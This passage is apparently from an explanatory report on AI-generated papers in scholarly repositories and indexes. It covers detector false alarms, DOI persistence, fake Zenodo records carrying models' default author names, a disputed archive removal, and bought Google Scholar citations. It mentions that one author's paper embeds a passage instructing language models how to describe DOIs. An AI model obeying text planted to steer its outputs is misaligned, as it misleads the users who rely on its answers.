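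To test whether the classifiers were detecting bad mathematics, Huang and colleagues also had another model judge whether each proof was correct. The classifiers flagged correct machine-written proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, and flagged none of the human proofs that the judge found wrong. The classifiers were responding to style, so a flag is no reason to doubt a proof's correctness.

Text that a person wrote and a model polished is harder to classify. The text-based and image-based classifiers in *SnapJudge* flagged between 17 and 42 percent of polished peer reviews as AI, even at a very strict threshold. A later version with a separate category for polished text did much better on test data. On recent arXiv papers, though, it placed at most 1.1 percent of passages in that category in any month, and up to 31.1 percent in the AI-generated one. Huang and colleagues conclude that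 most authors who use models go beyond polishing. The classifier may instead be missing real polishing, which can involve many rounds and varied instructions, because the polished text in its training data was rewritten only once.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes trials in which identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. Pangram also rated a published article as 93 percent human although it contained long passages openly credited to ChatGPT. Because the article also included human material, the case doesn't establish a general error rate, but it shows that the label can differ from a document's known history.

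### Reviews and other papers on arXiv

In October 2025 arXiv justified its ban on unpublished computer science reviews by citing a rise in AI-written ones. The figures in Antoniak's study show how a rate and a count can point to different policies. Pangram flagged the titles and abstracts of 43.3 percent of the reviews from 2025 and 23.3 percent of the other papers. But arXiv received roughly 12,000 reviews in computer science that year and 142,000 other papers. The almost sixfold difference in numbers comes from the study's estimates of 4,783 AI-written reviews and 26,801 other AI-written papers. (Multiplying the yearly rates by the yearly totals gives higher counts, about 5,300 and 33,000, and a similar ratio.)

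Testing only abstracts overstates how many papers are machine-written, because some authors use a model to write only the abstract. When the study ran Pangram on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, only 57.9 percent were flagged again. This lowered the estimates for 2025 to about 26 percent of reviews and 16 percent of other papers. At those rates, machine-written papers of other kinds would outnumber machine-written reviews by about seven to one.

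The study's other method estimates the AI-written share of a whole group of papers from the adjectives they use. It initially reported that 13.1 percent of reviews from 2020 to 2022 were AI-written, when almost none could have been. The study corrected for this with

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{raw share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{1 - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

which is the same arithmetic as the bound for "these." A raw figure of about 38 percent for reviews in 2025 became 28.2 percent. The corrected figure for other papers was 18.9 percent, so the two methods agree on the pattern. If arXiv wanted to reduce the total number of AI-written papers that its moderators handle, it chose the smaller group.

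### The machine-written share of the literature

Published estimates run from under 3 percent to almost 90 percent, mostly because they count different things.

| Literature | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-access biomedical papers, December 2025 (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Papers with signs of any model help, including editing | 89% |
| arXiv computer science reviews, 2025 (Antoniak) | Titles and abstracts flagged by Pangram | 43.3% |
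| Other arXiv computer science papers, 2025 (Antoniak) | Titles and abstracts flagged by Pangram | 23.3% |
| arXiv mathematics, August 2026 (Huang and colleagues) | Prose passages flagged by a classifier | 23.1% |
| arXiv mathematics, August 2026 (Huang and colleagues) | Proofs flagged by a classifier | 17.6% |

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. Its classifier flagged 195 of 7,251 open-access medical articles, or 2.7 percent. The sample starts in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, which lowers the average. The classifier may also have missed lighter use, since it flagged only six of the fifteen articles that disclosed help from a language model with the writing. Only 3.1 percent of the flagged articles disclosed such help.

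The share of papers written with a model's help also varies by country. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that for 2025 as a whole it was 28 percent in the United Kingdom and 85 percent in South Korea, so results from two samples of medical papers could differ widely if the samples have different mixes of countries.

Nobody has directly measured what share of scholarship is AI-generated. Each figure in the table probably includes human research that a model only helped to write up, so the share is probably well below the highest figure.

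### False alarms

Critics of classifiers object that even a low error rate harms many people when a conference or publisher checks everything it receives. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, measured such errors on peer reviews. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews, and its competitor GPTZero flagged 1 percent. But many venues allow reviewers to polish their text with a model, and the two products labeled 3.1 and 3.4 percent of such reviews as AI-written. The conference NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished, an error rate of 3 percent would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

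A rule that treats machine-polished prose as suspect would also affect researchers unevenly. It would penalize many who are not native English speakers for using language models as permitted. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 37 percent of papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025 and 72 percent of those from elsewhere. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed three large preprint repositories and found that language models lower barriers for researchers who are not native English speakers.

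Defenders of detection can reply that a whole paper offers much more evidence than a short review. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18.4 percent) to its 2026 position-paper track for substantial AI use. It considered the share of each paper's passages that Pangram flagged, along with authors' declarations and submission patterns. Suppose a polished paper has twenty passages, each with a 3 percent chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half are flagged is about two in a trillion.

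But the errors may not be independent. If an author's style triggers the classifier throughout a paper, the chance of wrongly flagging the whole paper could be as high as 3 percent. Saha and colleagues have no data on how strongly errors within a paper are correlated, and they warn against applying their rate to whole papers in either direction.

False alarms matter less in estimates across a whole literature, because researchers can measure them on old papers and subtract them, as Antoniak's study did. This corrects only for errors on text that nobody ran through a model. Papers from before 2022 can't show how often a classifier mistakes text that a model polished for text that a model generated, which is now the more common problem.

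For a single paper, the safest way to use any of these methods is to treat a flag as a reason for a person to look more closely, as the Problematic Paper Screener's founders chose to do. Author names typical of language models are one lead. A duplicated image or a reference to a work that doesn't exist is stronger evidence than a high classifier score, because it is a defect in the paper itself.

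## What permanent identifiers guarantee

A DOI helps investigators because the registration agency stores a registration time that the depositor cannot change. But readers may wrongly assume that a paper with a permanent identifier is itself permanent.

### What persistence means

An identifier is persistent if it keeps leading to the object it names, or to a page about it, and if a description survives even when the file is gone. The agencies that register identifiers promise only this. According to DataCite's *DOI Persistence*, nobody can delete a published DOI or alter its characters.

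If Zenodo removes the green-light paper next year, the DOI should lead to a page with the paper's title, the man's name and a reason for the removal. The DOI would still be working as intended, although nobody could open the paper there. If Zenodo never notices the paper, the DOI will work just as well and lead to an invented result that no referee has read.

Sound work can also become unavailable. *Open Science needs reliable infrastructure* describes how about 20 preprints by one researcher became unreachable in November 2025 after the Center for Open Science's platform flagged the researcher's account as spam. Other people's preprints opened normally.

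A DataCite DOI is always in one of three states:

| State | Leads to a web page | Public can search its metadata | Repository can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | No | No | Yes |
| Registered | Yes | No | No |
| Findable | Yes | Yes | No |

Most DOIs that readers see are in the Findable state. When a repository withdraws an item, DataCite asks it to change the DOI's state to Registered and link the DOI to a page explaining the withdrawal. The metadata then disappear from public searches. According to DataCite's *DOI States*, other DataCite members can still see them, and the repository can make them public again.

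### Versions, retractions and tombstones

Zenodo gives each deposit two DOIs. The version DOI identifies one upload, and the concept DOI identifies the work across all its versions. If someone corrects a figure in a paper from 18 percent to 8 percent and uploads it again, the new file gets its own version DOI and the old DOI still leads to the old file. This lets readers see exactly what an earlier author cited. But it also means that a correction doesn't update citations of the first version, and a reader who follows one has to notice that a newer version exists.

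When a journal retracts an article, it normally publishes a notice explaining why and leaves the article online with a prominent mark. Readers can then see both the claim and the reason to distrust it. A repository more often removes the file and leaves a tombstone page. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends a full citation, the DOI, a statement that the item is no longer available, and the reason. The reason matters because readers should judge papers that cite the missing one differently if its data was invented than if it was uploaded by mistake.

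DataCite leaves repositories to create their own tombstone pages. A repository without the resources to make one can point the DOI to a generic page that DataCite provides. The DOI then still resolves, but a reader learns nothing about what it used to identify.

### The Ghost Couple study

Language models often produce the same name when a user asks for a made-up scientist. Brzozowski and Chung started from this pattern to find the 1,655 Zenodo records with invented journals.

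In March and May 2026, researchers sent versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini sets of 30 requests and used software to count the names in the answers. One set asked for a single person, such as a fictional marine biologist, and another asked for two, such as a paper's co-authors. Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in 66 percent of answers to the first set and paired her with Marcus Chen in 23 percent of answers to the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in 93 percent and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37 percent. GPT models used Elara Voss most often, in up to 23 percent of answers, but did not regularly pair her with any other name.

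Newer Claude models use these names less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named Vasquez in 6 percent of answers and never produced the couple. Brzozowski and Chung infer that Anthropic suppressed the names on purpose, though a change in training data could have had the same effect.

They also conclude that the two names occur together far more often than chance would produce. If $a$ of the 30 answers contain Vasquez, $b$ contain Chen, and the model picks the names independently, about $ab/30$ answers should contain both. For Claude Sonnet 4, $a$ is 18 and $b$ is 9, so we would expect 5.4 answers with both names by chance, and the model gave 7, which is only slightly more. But across all nine Claude versions we would expect about 13 and the models gave 26, so the names do seem to tend to appear together.

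Brzozowski and Chung then looked for the names in the scholarly literature. Two journal titles appeared among the papers they collected, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Crossref has no journal with either exact title. A search of Zenodo for the two titles returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers that their authors had published in a real journal with a similar name and uploaded with the publisher's DOIs. The other 1,655 had Zenodo DOIs and no link to a publisher's version.

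A depositor can type any publication date into Zenodo, and these records listed dates from 2020 to 2023. DataCite's server adds its own registration time, which the depositor can't edit. For 99 percent of the records, that time was in March or April 2026.

Brzozowski and Chung call this proof of deliberate backdating. The gap alone proves little, because a scholar may legitimately upload a 2021 article in 2026. It is suspicious here because the journals are fake. Both have working websites with PDFs, but their DOIs don't resolve, and one site displays the registration number of a real Chinese journal. An article could still have been on one of these sites for years. But the most frequent author in the Zenodo records, with 77 papers, is Elena Vasquez, the name that a model released in 2025 generates most often, so the papers probably don't date from 2021.

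The timing also suggests automation. Through 2025, one or two such records appeared each month. Then came 991 in March 2026 and 666 in April, or about 32 and 22 a day. (These two figures add up to 1,657, slightly more than the stated total, so at least one of the counts must be a little off.)

The evidence that a language model wrote all of these papers is weaker than the evidence that the journals are fake. Vasquez, the most frequent author, appears on fewer than 5 percent of the records, and none of the other most frequent authors' names was a default in the tests. Brzozowski and Chung stress that she ranked first even though they searched only for journal titles, but this is less surprising because they had picked those titles from papers with the models' favorite names on them. They also acknowledge that some of the names may belong to real researchers.

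A similar rise appeared on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers share papers. Pages that combined two of the surnames the models use most often became much more common from December 2025 and peaked at 62 in April 2026, while combinations of ordinary surnames such as Ramirez and Weber stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The researchers collected three pages of search results for the models' surnames and only one for the others, which could exaggerate the gap but doesn't obviously explain why the rise was so sudden.

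In May 2026, Semantic Scholar contained none of the 1,655 records, and Brzozowski and Chung say the contamination had not yet spread. The fake papers cited real ones, but the real papers' "cited by" lists did not yet include the fakes. The study also reports ghost names in Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, but those come from other papers, including two by "Elara Voss."

Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reported on the records in August but did not mention any being removed. There seems to be no later public report on whether Zenodo has taken them down or an index has picked them up. Brzozowski warned Maiberg that the names may soon stop revealing which model wrote a text. The names are now all over the web, so other companies' models can learn them too.

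### Zenodo's rules on AI

The ghost records would break Zenodo's rules even if people had written every word. *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* excludes material from fake journals and requires permission for bulk uploads from a journal. A moderator can enforce these rules by looking up the journal.

Papers from sincere authors who relied heavily on a model are harder to judge. An earlier version of *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* mentioned machine-generated material only as one example of content that isn't research. The rules Zenodo published in April 2026 put it in its own category. The test is whether people did research that underlies the deposit, and authors don't have to avoid AI.

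*What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* lets researchers use a model to edit or translate text, write code, help analyze data or search the literature, provided they check its output. Under the policy, they should disclose substantial use, but failing to do so is not by itself a reason for removal. Even a dataset made entirely of AI output can be acceptable if the research is about generative models and the depositor documents the method.

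The policy rules out papers that someone obtained by prompting a model and uploaded without further research, AI-written reviews without original analysis, and bulk submissions of AI-generated content. Moderators can look for warning signs such as invented references, internal contradictions, and central ideas that came from the model rather than the uploader.

That last sign would count even against a correct proof that a model found and Lean confirmed, because the policy has no exception for results that anyone can check by computer. Zenodo could argue that a simple rule is worth this drawback, since very few of the AI-written papers it receives are likely to include such a proof.

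*How does Zenodo deal with spam?* says that Zenodo's moderators are not domain experts and cannot evaluate scientific quality. But to apply the policy, they must decide whether a paper has a research basis. This requires judging whether its findings have support, which is close to judging quality. They can manage this for a lab study with no data, but they have much less to look for in a work of literary theory, where the research consists of reading and thinking.

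Zenodo relies heavily on indirect signs. Its spam classifier approves or blocks some users automatically, and human moderators handle others. Zenodo can also keep search engines from indexing records by users it hasn't yet approved. *What can I do to avoid spam detection?* encourages people to register with a university email address. This is sensible advice, but it puts independent scholars at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their work.

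Zenodo has good reason to want quick ways to check deposits. In a 2025 talk, *The dark corners of open science*, Ioannidis (who works on Zenodo at CERN) and Gruenpeter described exponential growth in AI-generated content that is hard to tell from legitimate research. If Zenodo studied every deposit closely, it would need far more staff and would no longer be the quick, open service that many researchers value.

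### The removal of the Crimson Hexagonal Archive

On 19 June 2026 Zenodo banned the account behind the Crimson Hexagonal Archive and removed all its records. The archive was a large collection of linked essays, datasets, poems and critical editions by Lee Sharks, who cites a doctorate in comparative literature from the University of Michigan. Nearly everything public about the case comes from Sharks, and no news outlet or outside researcher appears to have investigated it.

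In *Loud Exclusion at Repository Scale*, Sharks (2026) counted about 870 works and more than 1,060 DOIs. According to Sharks, Zenodo's stated reason by email was that the submissions were "substantially AI-generated without a verifiable research basis", and it called the decision final. The public tombstone gave a vaguer reason, that the content was out of scope.

Sharks's main complaint is that Zenodo gave one reason for hundreds of very different works. Zenodo did not say which records its staff had examined, or whether they had read any in full. The archive included a collection of 176 dated, annotated captures of AI search answers. If the documentation was adequate, this looks like the kind of research on generative models that Zenodo's policy permits. Sharks also argues that AI assistance is not evidence that a work lacks research. This is consistent with Zenodo's policy, so the dispute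 is about whether there was research behind these particular works.

Sharks's evidence on this point is mixed. An outsider could examine the datasets and editions. Sharks also cites the archive's 3.4 million words, but length is a poor sign of research now that a model can produce a long text in minutes. Sharks had several language models criticize and cross-check the theoretical papers. This may have caught some mistakes, but models trained on much the same text can make the same errors, and they can't confirm that a person did the underlying work.

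The pace of deposits may have counted against the archive. Zenodo numbers its records roughly in order, and more than half of the DOIs that Sharks later listed are above 19 million, a number Zenodo reached only after early March 2026. So hundreds of works probably went up in about fifteen weeks. A moderator could easily have seen this as bulk submission, although someone moving a decade of writing into an archive would produce the same pattern.

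The author names could also have caused trouble. Sharks writes under many invented names, in the tradition of the Portuguese poet Fernando Pessoa, who gave his imaginary authors their own styles and biographies. To a moderator looking for fake researchers, these legitimate pen names could look much like the Ghost Couple.

The strongest objection, however much AI Sharks used, is that the archive also contained work by other people, including the poet John Guzlowski and two musicians from Detroit. Sharks reports that none of them received notice before their work disappeared. A contributor whose poem involved no AI has a fair complaint if it vanished because of someone else's essays, even though Zenodo holds the depositor responsible for everything in an account and contacting each contributor would take time.

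In *What if I was wrongly blocked for spam?*, Zenodo admits that its software and moderators make errors, and promises to restore legitimate research. Sharks was told that no other channel would change the outcome. Two other users had complained on Zenodo's public issue tracker in February 2026 about blocked accounts and missing records, but Zenodo has not confirmed that those were errors. Lucente (2026), another affected user, supports Sharks's campaign in *External Reference and Public Measurement on the Zenodo GitHub Repository*. Lucente's account mostly describes how Sharks had publicized Lucente's own case, so it is not independent evidence about the archive.

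Sharks points out that Zenodo trains its spam classifier on removed spam. This improves the classifier, but a wrongly removed essay could make it more likely to flag similar essays. The worry is reasonable, though Sharks acknowledges not knowing whether the archive's records entered the training data.

Nobody outside the dispute can tell from the available evidence whether the removal was right. An outsider could start by checking the sources and data of fifty of the works, chosen at random. Zenodo could do the same and then restore only some of the records.

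Removals are much less controversial when there is evidence about each paper. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how a group of scientists found 15 papers on the preprint server SSRN by authors who did not exist. The scientists could point to the real article each paper was copied from. SSRN removed 11 for confirmed plagiarism, and the other four after Retraction Watch asked about them.

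### Did the archive's DOIs persist?

Three days after the removal, Sharks checked what was left. The list of DOIs had grown to 1,817, which makes sense for about 870 works with two DOIs each and some extra versions. In *DOIs ≠ Permanent Identifiers* (2026), Sharks reports that DataCite's public interface still returned full metadata for 946 of them and a "not found" error for 871. (A companion dataset gives 963 and 871, which add up to more than 1,817.)

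Sharks concludes that the metadata for the 871 had been erased and that DOIs are therefore not permanent. DataCite's documentation suggests that the repository may only have changed the DOIs from Findable to Registered. A Registered DOI doesn't appear in the public interface, but it still leads to a web page, and DataCite keeps its metadata. Even the command in DataCite's *Delete Metadata for DOI* only makes this change, which a repository can reverse. KCWorks, a repository that runs on the same software as Zenodo, describes the same change in *Content Moderation* for records that its staff remove.

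The damage was probably also smaller than Sharks estimates. Most of the surviving entries were for version DOIs, so Sharks infers that most of the missing ones were concept DOIs. In Sharks's own example, one deposit's version DOI worked but its concept DOI did not. There were about as many missing DOIs as works, so if each work lost its concept DOI and kept a version DOI, nearly every work still had a public description. That is hard to reconcile with Sharks's claim that 851 works had no surviving description anywhere in DataCite's public records.

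Still, Sharks found a gap between what DataCite recommends and what readers got. Some removed records led to a tombstone with a citation, but Sharks reports that many others led to a page without a title, author or reason for removal. Someone who found one of those DOIs in a bibliography could learn that a record had been removed but not what it was. Readers can count on finding a description only if the repository keeps it public.

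### Copies that outlive a removal

Many people and programs may already have copied a file or its description by the time Zenodo removes the record. Ioannidis and Gruenpeter complain of covert harvesting so aggressive that it threatens to force repositories offline.

Nobody notifies these collectors of a removal. Suppose a company that runs a research chatbot copies the green-light paper five days after the man uploads it, and Zenodo removes it on day 40. The record then stops appearing in DataCite's public feed. DataCite's *How can I detect removed records, including retractions, with the REST API?* recommends that collectors log in with a member account and ask for DOIs in the Registered state. A company without an account would have to find removals by comparing its stored list with a fresh one. If it never does, the chatbot can keep citing the paper indefinitely.

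Copying can also make a record look more impressive than it was. One item in the Crimson Hexagonal Archive listed the deposits of a contributor, Owens, who had made one so far. A website that collects papers copied the item's description and added that Owens and colleagues had "studied this question." The copy dates from before the removal, so it doesn't show whether the website later took it down.

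Authors can also republish what a repository removes, as they are entitled to, so removal from Zenodo may do little to keep a text out of later training data. Sharks had already put the full text of 993 works on a blog, and on the day of the ban added a registry and a file that maps the old DOIs to the new locations. The site's settings explicitly allow AI crawlers. Sharks's paper on DOIs also includes a passage telling language models not to describe DOIs as permanent without qualification.

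Removal is therefore most effective when it happens early. In May 2026, the ghost records already had DOIs, but Zenodo could still have removed them before Semantic Scholar indexed them. Hiding new users' records from search engines until someone approves them helps for the same reason, though it does not stop collectors that get their data from DataCite.

After copies have spread, the tombstone is the most useful thing a repository still controls. A company that holds a copy of the green-light paper could have its software look up the DOI every week and drop the paper from the chatbot's collection if the public record was marked "withdrawn: no experiment took place." If the record has vanished from public search, the software gets the same "not found" error as for a mistyped DOI.

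## How search indexes take in unreviewed papers

Most readers find papers through a scholarly index rather than by browsing repositories. Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex all include unreviewed papers. They differ mainly in which sources they cover and how much information they show about a paper's status.

### What each index accepts

Google Scholar comes closest to accepting anything that looks like a paper. According to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, an author can put a PDF on a personal website. The title should be in large type at the top, with the authors' names below it and a section headed "References" or "Bibliography" at the end. Google's crawlers should then find the file within several weeks. A site must consist mainly of scholarly articles, but these can be drafts, dissertations or preprints and need not be peer reviewed.

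The layout matters because software has to pick out the title, authors and references. The green-light paper would pass easily, while a sound paper from 1970 could fail if the only copy is a scanned image without searchable text.

Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week, but changes to papers it already lists usually take six to nine months to appear, and can take several years on very large sites. A withdrawal notice could therefore take much longer to reach the index than the paper did. Google Scholar's guidelines list the metadata a website should supply, such as author, date and journal, but none of these fields records whether anyone has reviewed or retracted the paper.

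Semantic Scholar, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI runs, is choosier about where papers come from. Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, describe more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv, publishers and the institute's own web crawler. An undated copy of Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the index may filter out a paper unless it comes from an approved source or from a peer-reviewed journal in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a vetted list. Authors can ask Semantic Scholar to add a PDF, but not one hosted on ResearchGate or SSRN. (The copy refers to an OpenAI model from 2023, so the rules may have changed.)

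Semantic Scholar's list of approved sources may be why none of the Zenodo records with invented journals had reached it by May 2026. But arXiv is on the list, so unreviewed papers still get in. Kinney and colleagues describe software that merges duplicates, summarizes papers and classifies them by field, but they mention no step that checks for peer review or retraction.

OpenAlex rejects the idea of a quality threshold. In its answer to a question about predatory journals, it argues that traditional indexes leave out excellent work because it isn't in English or comes from poorer countries. Some universities also use its data to study deceptive publishers, which they couldn't do if it excluded them. And users can filter out bad papers themselves, but they can't add good ones that are missing. These arguments are strong for a research database but weaker for a chatbot built on the whole collection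 without a filter.

By default, OpenAlex searches a core of more than 320 million works and hides the roughly 190 million with poorer metadata. OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus* describes the hidden works as mostly datasets and records found in a single repository.

The obscure deposits that this keeps out of ordinary searches are mostly old ones. When a repository record matches nothing in the database, OpenAlex creates a new work for it. OpenAlex's *Repositories* explains that unmatched records from the November 2025 expansion went into the hidden group, while those harvested since then go into the core. If the man uploaded his green-light paper today, it would probably show up in a default search, while a careful thesis from 2015 might stay hidden.

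OpenAlex also gives more information about a paper's status than the other two. It labels each copy as the submitted, accepted or published version, and "submitted" is the closest thing to a warning that nobody has reviewed the text. When a repository doesn't supply the version, OpenAlex works it out automatically. Repository managers most often complain that it labels accepted or published papers as submitted.

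A separate yes-or-no field shows whether a journal has retracted a paper. *Retractions data update* (Portenoy, March 2024) announced that OpenAlex had wrongly marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern. OpenAlex fixed the error. The underlying data come from Retraction Watch, and Crossref now distributes them with its own metadata, so other indexes can use them. But repositories usually remove papers without retracting them, so a "no" in this field is weak evidence that a preprint is reliable.

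### Chatbot phrases on Google Scholar

Early versions of ChatGPT often answered questions about recent events with a disclaimer about the limits of their training data. Some authors pasted these disclaimers into their papers without noticing. For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, an early systematic study of such papers, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar for "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data" and retrieved 227 papers.

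They then read the papers and set aside 88 that acknowledged the chatbot or had a legitimate reason to include its words. The remaining 139, or 61 percent, appeared to use a chatbot deceptively or without saying so.

| Where the paper appeared | Computing | Environment | Health | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals in major databases | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Other journals | 18 | 18 | 13 | 40 | 89 |
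| University collections of student papers | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Working papers, mostly preprints | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 20 | 60 | 139 |

Journals had published 108 of the papers, and only 12 were working papers. A careful referee would have objected to a sentence about the author's last knowledge update, so review at many of these journals must have been poor or absent. An index limited to journal articles would still have included most of these papers.

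Haider and colleagues stress that 57 percent of the papers were about computing, the environment or health, subjects they consider vulnerable to influence operations. The environment and health alone make up 34 percent. They don't compare these figures with the overall mix of subjects on Google Scholar, so the result doesn't show that people who misuse chatbots favor sensitive topics. The search phrases may also have skewed the sample, because a chatbot is more likely to mention its last update when someone asks about a current issue.

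The researchers searched Google for the exact titles of the 47 health and environment papers to see how far they had spread, and checked the results by hand. The papers appeared at 102 web addresses. ResearchGate had 28 of these, more than any other site. Others were on the conference platform EasyChair, on Twitter and on ORCID, where researchers list their publications. Tweets and ORCID entries usually point to a paper rather than contain it, so there were probably fewer full copies than addresses.

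The study calls the papers "GPT-fabricated," but the researchers judged how the chatbot's words appeared in the text and whether the paper acknowledged them. They did not investigate whether anyone had done the reported research, so some of the 139 papers may describe real work by people who used a chatbot carelessly.

### What a phrase search misses

Searching for leftover chatbot phrases catches only authors who didn't read their own papers closely. *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024) put the number of papers known from such phrases at a few dozen, out of several million published each year, and noted that an author can avoid detection by deleting the phrase. Newer chatbots are also less likely to produce these disclaimers because they often search the web before answering.

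Later counts are larger but have the same weakness. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analyzes 500 suspected cases collected by November 2024, most of them identified by typical chatbot wording. Glynn thinks they are a small fraction of the total. In Glynn's collection, undeclared use seemed to appear in journals with higher citation metrics and publication fees, whereas most of the papers Haider and colleagues found were in journals outside the major databases. Neither collection is a random sample, so they can't show which journals have the bigger problem.

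*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) reports that a scan of computer science surveys on arXiv for phrases such as "my knowledge cutoff" found several matches. Antoniak's study estimated from titles and abstracts that about 4,800 of the computer science reviews posted in 2025 were AI-written. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the phrase search missed nearly all of the AI-written reviews.

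The survey study therefore tried other signals, such as repetitive wording and reference lists that overlap unusually often between papers by different authors. These signals can flag a paper even after someone has deleted the disclaimers, but they can also cause false alarms, since two people who survey the same small field should cite many of the same works.

### Evidence hacking

Haider and colleagues propose the term "evidence hacking" for the "strategic and coordinated malicious manipulation of society's evidence base." For example, a few months before a vote on banning its pesticide, a manufacturer could upload thirty invented studies that found the chemical harmless. A journalist who searched for the chemical would then see what looked like a large body of research.

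The study doesn't document a case of deliberate manipulation. It shows that questionable papers on policy subjects are easy to find, but those papers would look the same whether they came from a propagandist or a student rushing to finish an assignment. Haider and colleagues cite 2023 research by Tripodi and others as showing that people have exploited Google Scholar to manipulate the evidence on politically charged issues and to promote conspiracy theories. This makes the worry more credible, but it doesn't show that anyone has run a campaign to plant AI-generated papers.

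Some people certainly have a motive to publish misleading research. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. They needed laboratories and cooperative scientists, but someone with a language model could produce the text of thirty studies in an afternoon.

The thirty studies might not have much effect. Campaigners can already find weak or outdated papers to quote, and Google Scholar's ranking puts new papers without citations at a disadvantage. Someone who wanted people to notice planted papers would therefore have a reason to fake citations too.

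### Inflated citation counts

Long before ChatGPT, *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) showed that a search index could take in unreviewed papers. In April 2012, the team posted six documents under the name of an invented researcher, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador. They took the text from their research group's website and put it through Google Translate. Each document cited 129 of the group's own papers, for a total of 774 citations.

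Google Scholar indexed the documents within a month and counted the citations. Robinson-García, who was early in his career, went from 4 citations to 29. Torres-Salinas went from 227 to 416, and Delgado López-Cózar from 862 to 1,297. Because many of the cited papers had coauthors, 47 researchers gained citations in all.

Google deleted the invented researcher's documents two days after the group announced what it had done. It also removed the three authors' own profiles. Because Google was responding to a public confession, the deletion does not show that it would have caught the fraud otherwise.

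In a more recent test, *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 20 papers under a fictional author's name and created a Google Scholar profile for that author. They then bought 50 citations from a company that sold them.

The team had found the company while investigating five real scientists with suspicious profiles. They compared each one with a similar scientist and checked how many of the citations from their best year also appeared in Scopus, a commercial index whose advisory board selects journals. Tay puts Scopus at about 90 million works, far fewer than OpenAlex. The count was 96 percent lower in Scopus for the suspicious scientists, compared with 43 percent lower for the ordinary ones. The team also examined the ten papers that cited each suspicious scientist most. Of these 50 papers, 18 listed the scientist's work in the bibliography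 but never cited it in the text.

The team chose these five people because their records looked odd, so the comparison can't show how common bought citations are. To search more widely, Ibrahim and colleagues devised a measure called the citation concentration index, or $c^2$-index. It is the largest number $n$ for which at least $n$ papers each cite the scientist at least $n$ times. They multiply it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers:

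$$\text{adjusted index} = c^2 \times \frac{\text{citations from papers that cite the scientist at least } c^2 \text{ times}}{\text{all citations to the scientist}}$$

If 40 papers each cite someone at least 40 times, and those papers supply a tenth of all that person's citations, the adjusted index is 4. In a database of over 200 million papers, 485 scientists had an adjusted index of 5 or more. They included all four scientists the team checked because of public scandals over editing, self-citation or self-publishing. No Nobel laureate scored above 2.

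A high score is a reason to look at someone's citations, but the founder of a small field might earn one honestly. A low score doesn't rule out bought citations, because 50 of them, each in a different paper, would give a scientist a $c^2$-index of only 1.

Inflated citation counts can affect careers. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed faculty at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities, and most respondents said they consider citations when they evaluate candidates. Over 60 percent of those respondents get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar.

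### Findable, highly ranked and trusted

Most of the evidence in these studies is about whether people can find bad papers, though the studies are sometimes taken to show that such papers mislead readers. Haider and colleagues found the papers they studied by searching for a chatbot's disclaimer. Nobody looking for research on fish farming would search for that, so the study doesn't show how high the papers rank in ordinary searches.

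Google Scholar ranks older, highly cited papers higher, so a new fake should appear well down the results for "sleep and memory." This ranking offers less protection on a narrow question. If hardly anyone has studied green light and word recall, the man's paper could come first even with no citations.

Google Scholar groups the versions of a work and combines their citations, according to its *Publisher Support* page. This is fair to a scientist whose preprint was cited before a journal published it, but citations to an unreviewed version, including bought ones, can also raise the whole group in search results.

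Neither the planted-paper experiments nor Haider and colleagues' study measured whether readers trust what they find. The survey of faculty comes closest, but it concerns trust in citation counts, which a hiring committee may use without reading the papers behind them.

Software can also treat a high citation count as a reason to rely on a paper. The copy of Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the service doesn't endorse the claims in any paper. It also describes "Topic pages," on which a language model defined a term using passages from the most cited paper on the topic. These pages covered only computer science. For an obscure term, a few dozen bought citations could have been enough to change which paper supplied the definition.

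## Fabricated references in the citation record

Some of the references included in citation counts are to works that nobody wrote. Language models produce such references easily because references follow a predictable format. A model can fill in an author who works on the topic, a journal that covers it and a title made of the usual words, even if no such paper exists. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20 percent of the 176 references were to works that don't exist.

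### Four faults

People who complain about "fake citations" may mean any of four faults, and researchers can measure only two of them well.

| What is wrong | Example | How well anyone can count it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work doesn't exist | An invented follow-up study of green light in older adults | Well, by searching for the title |
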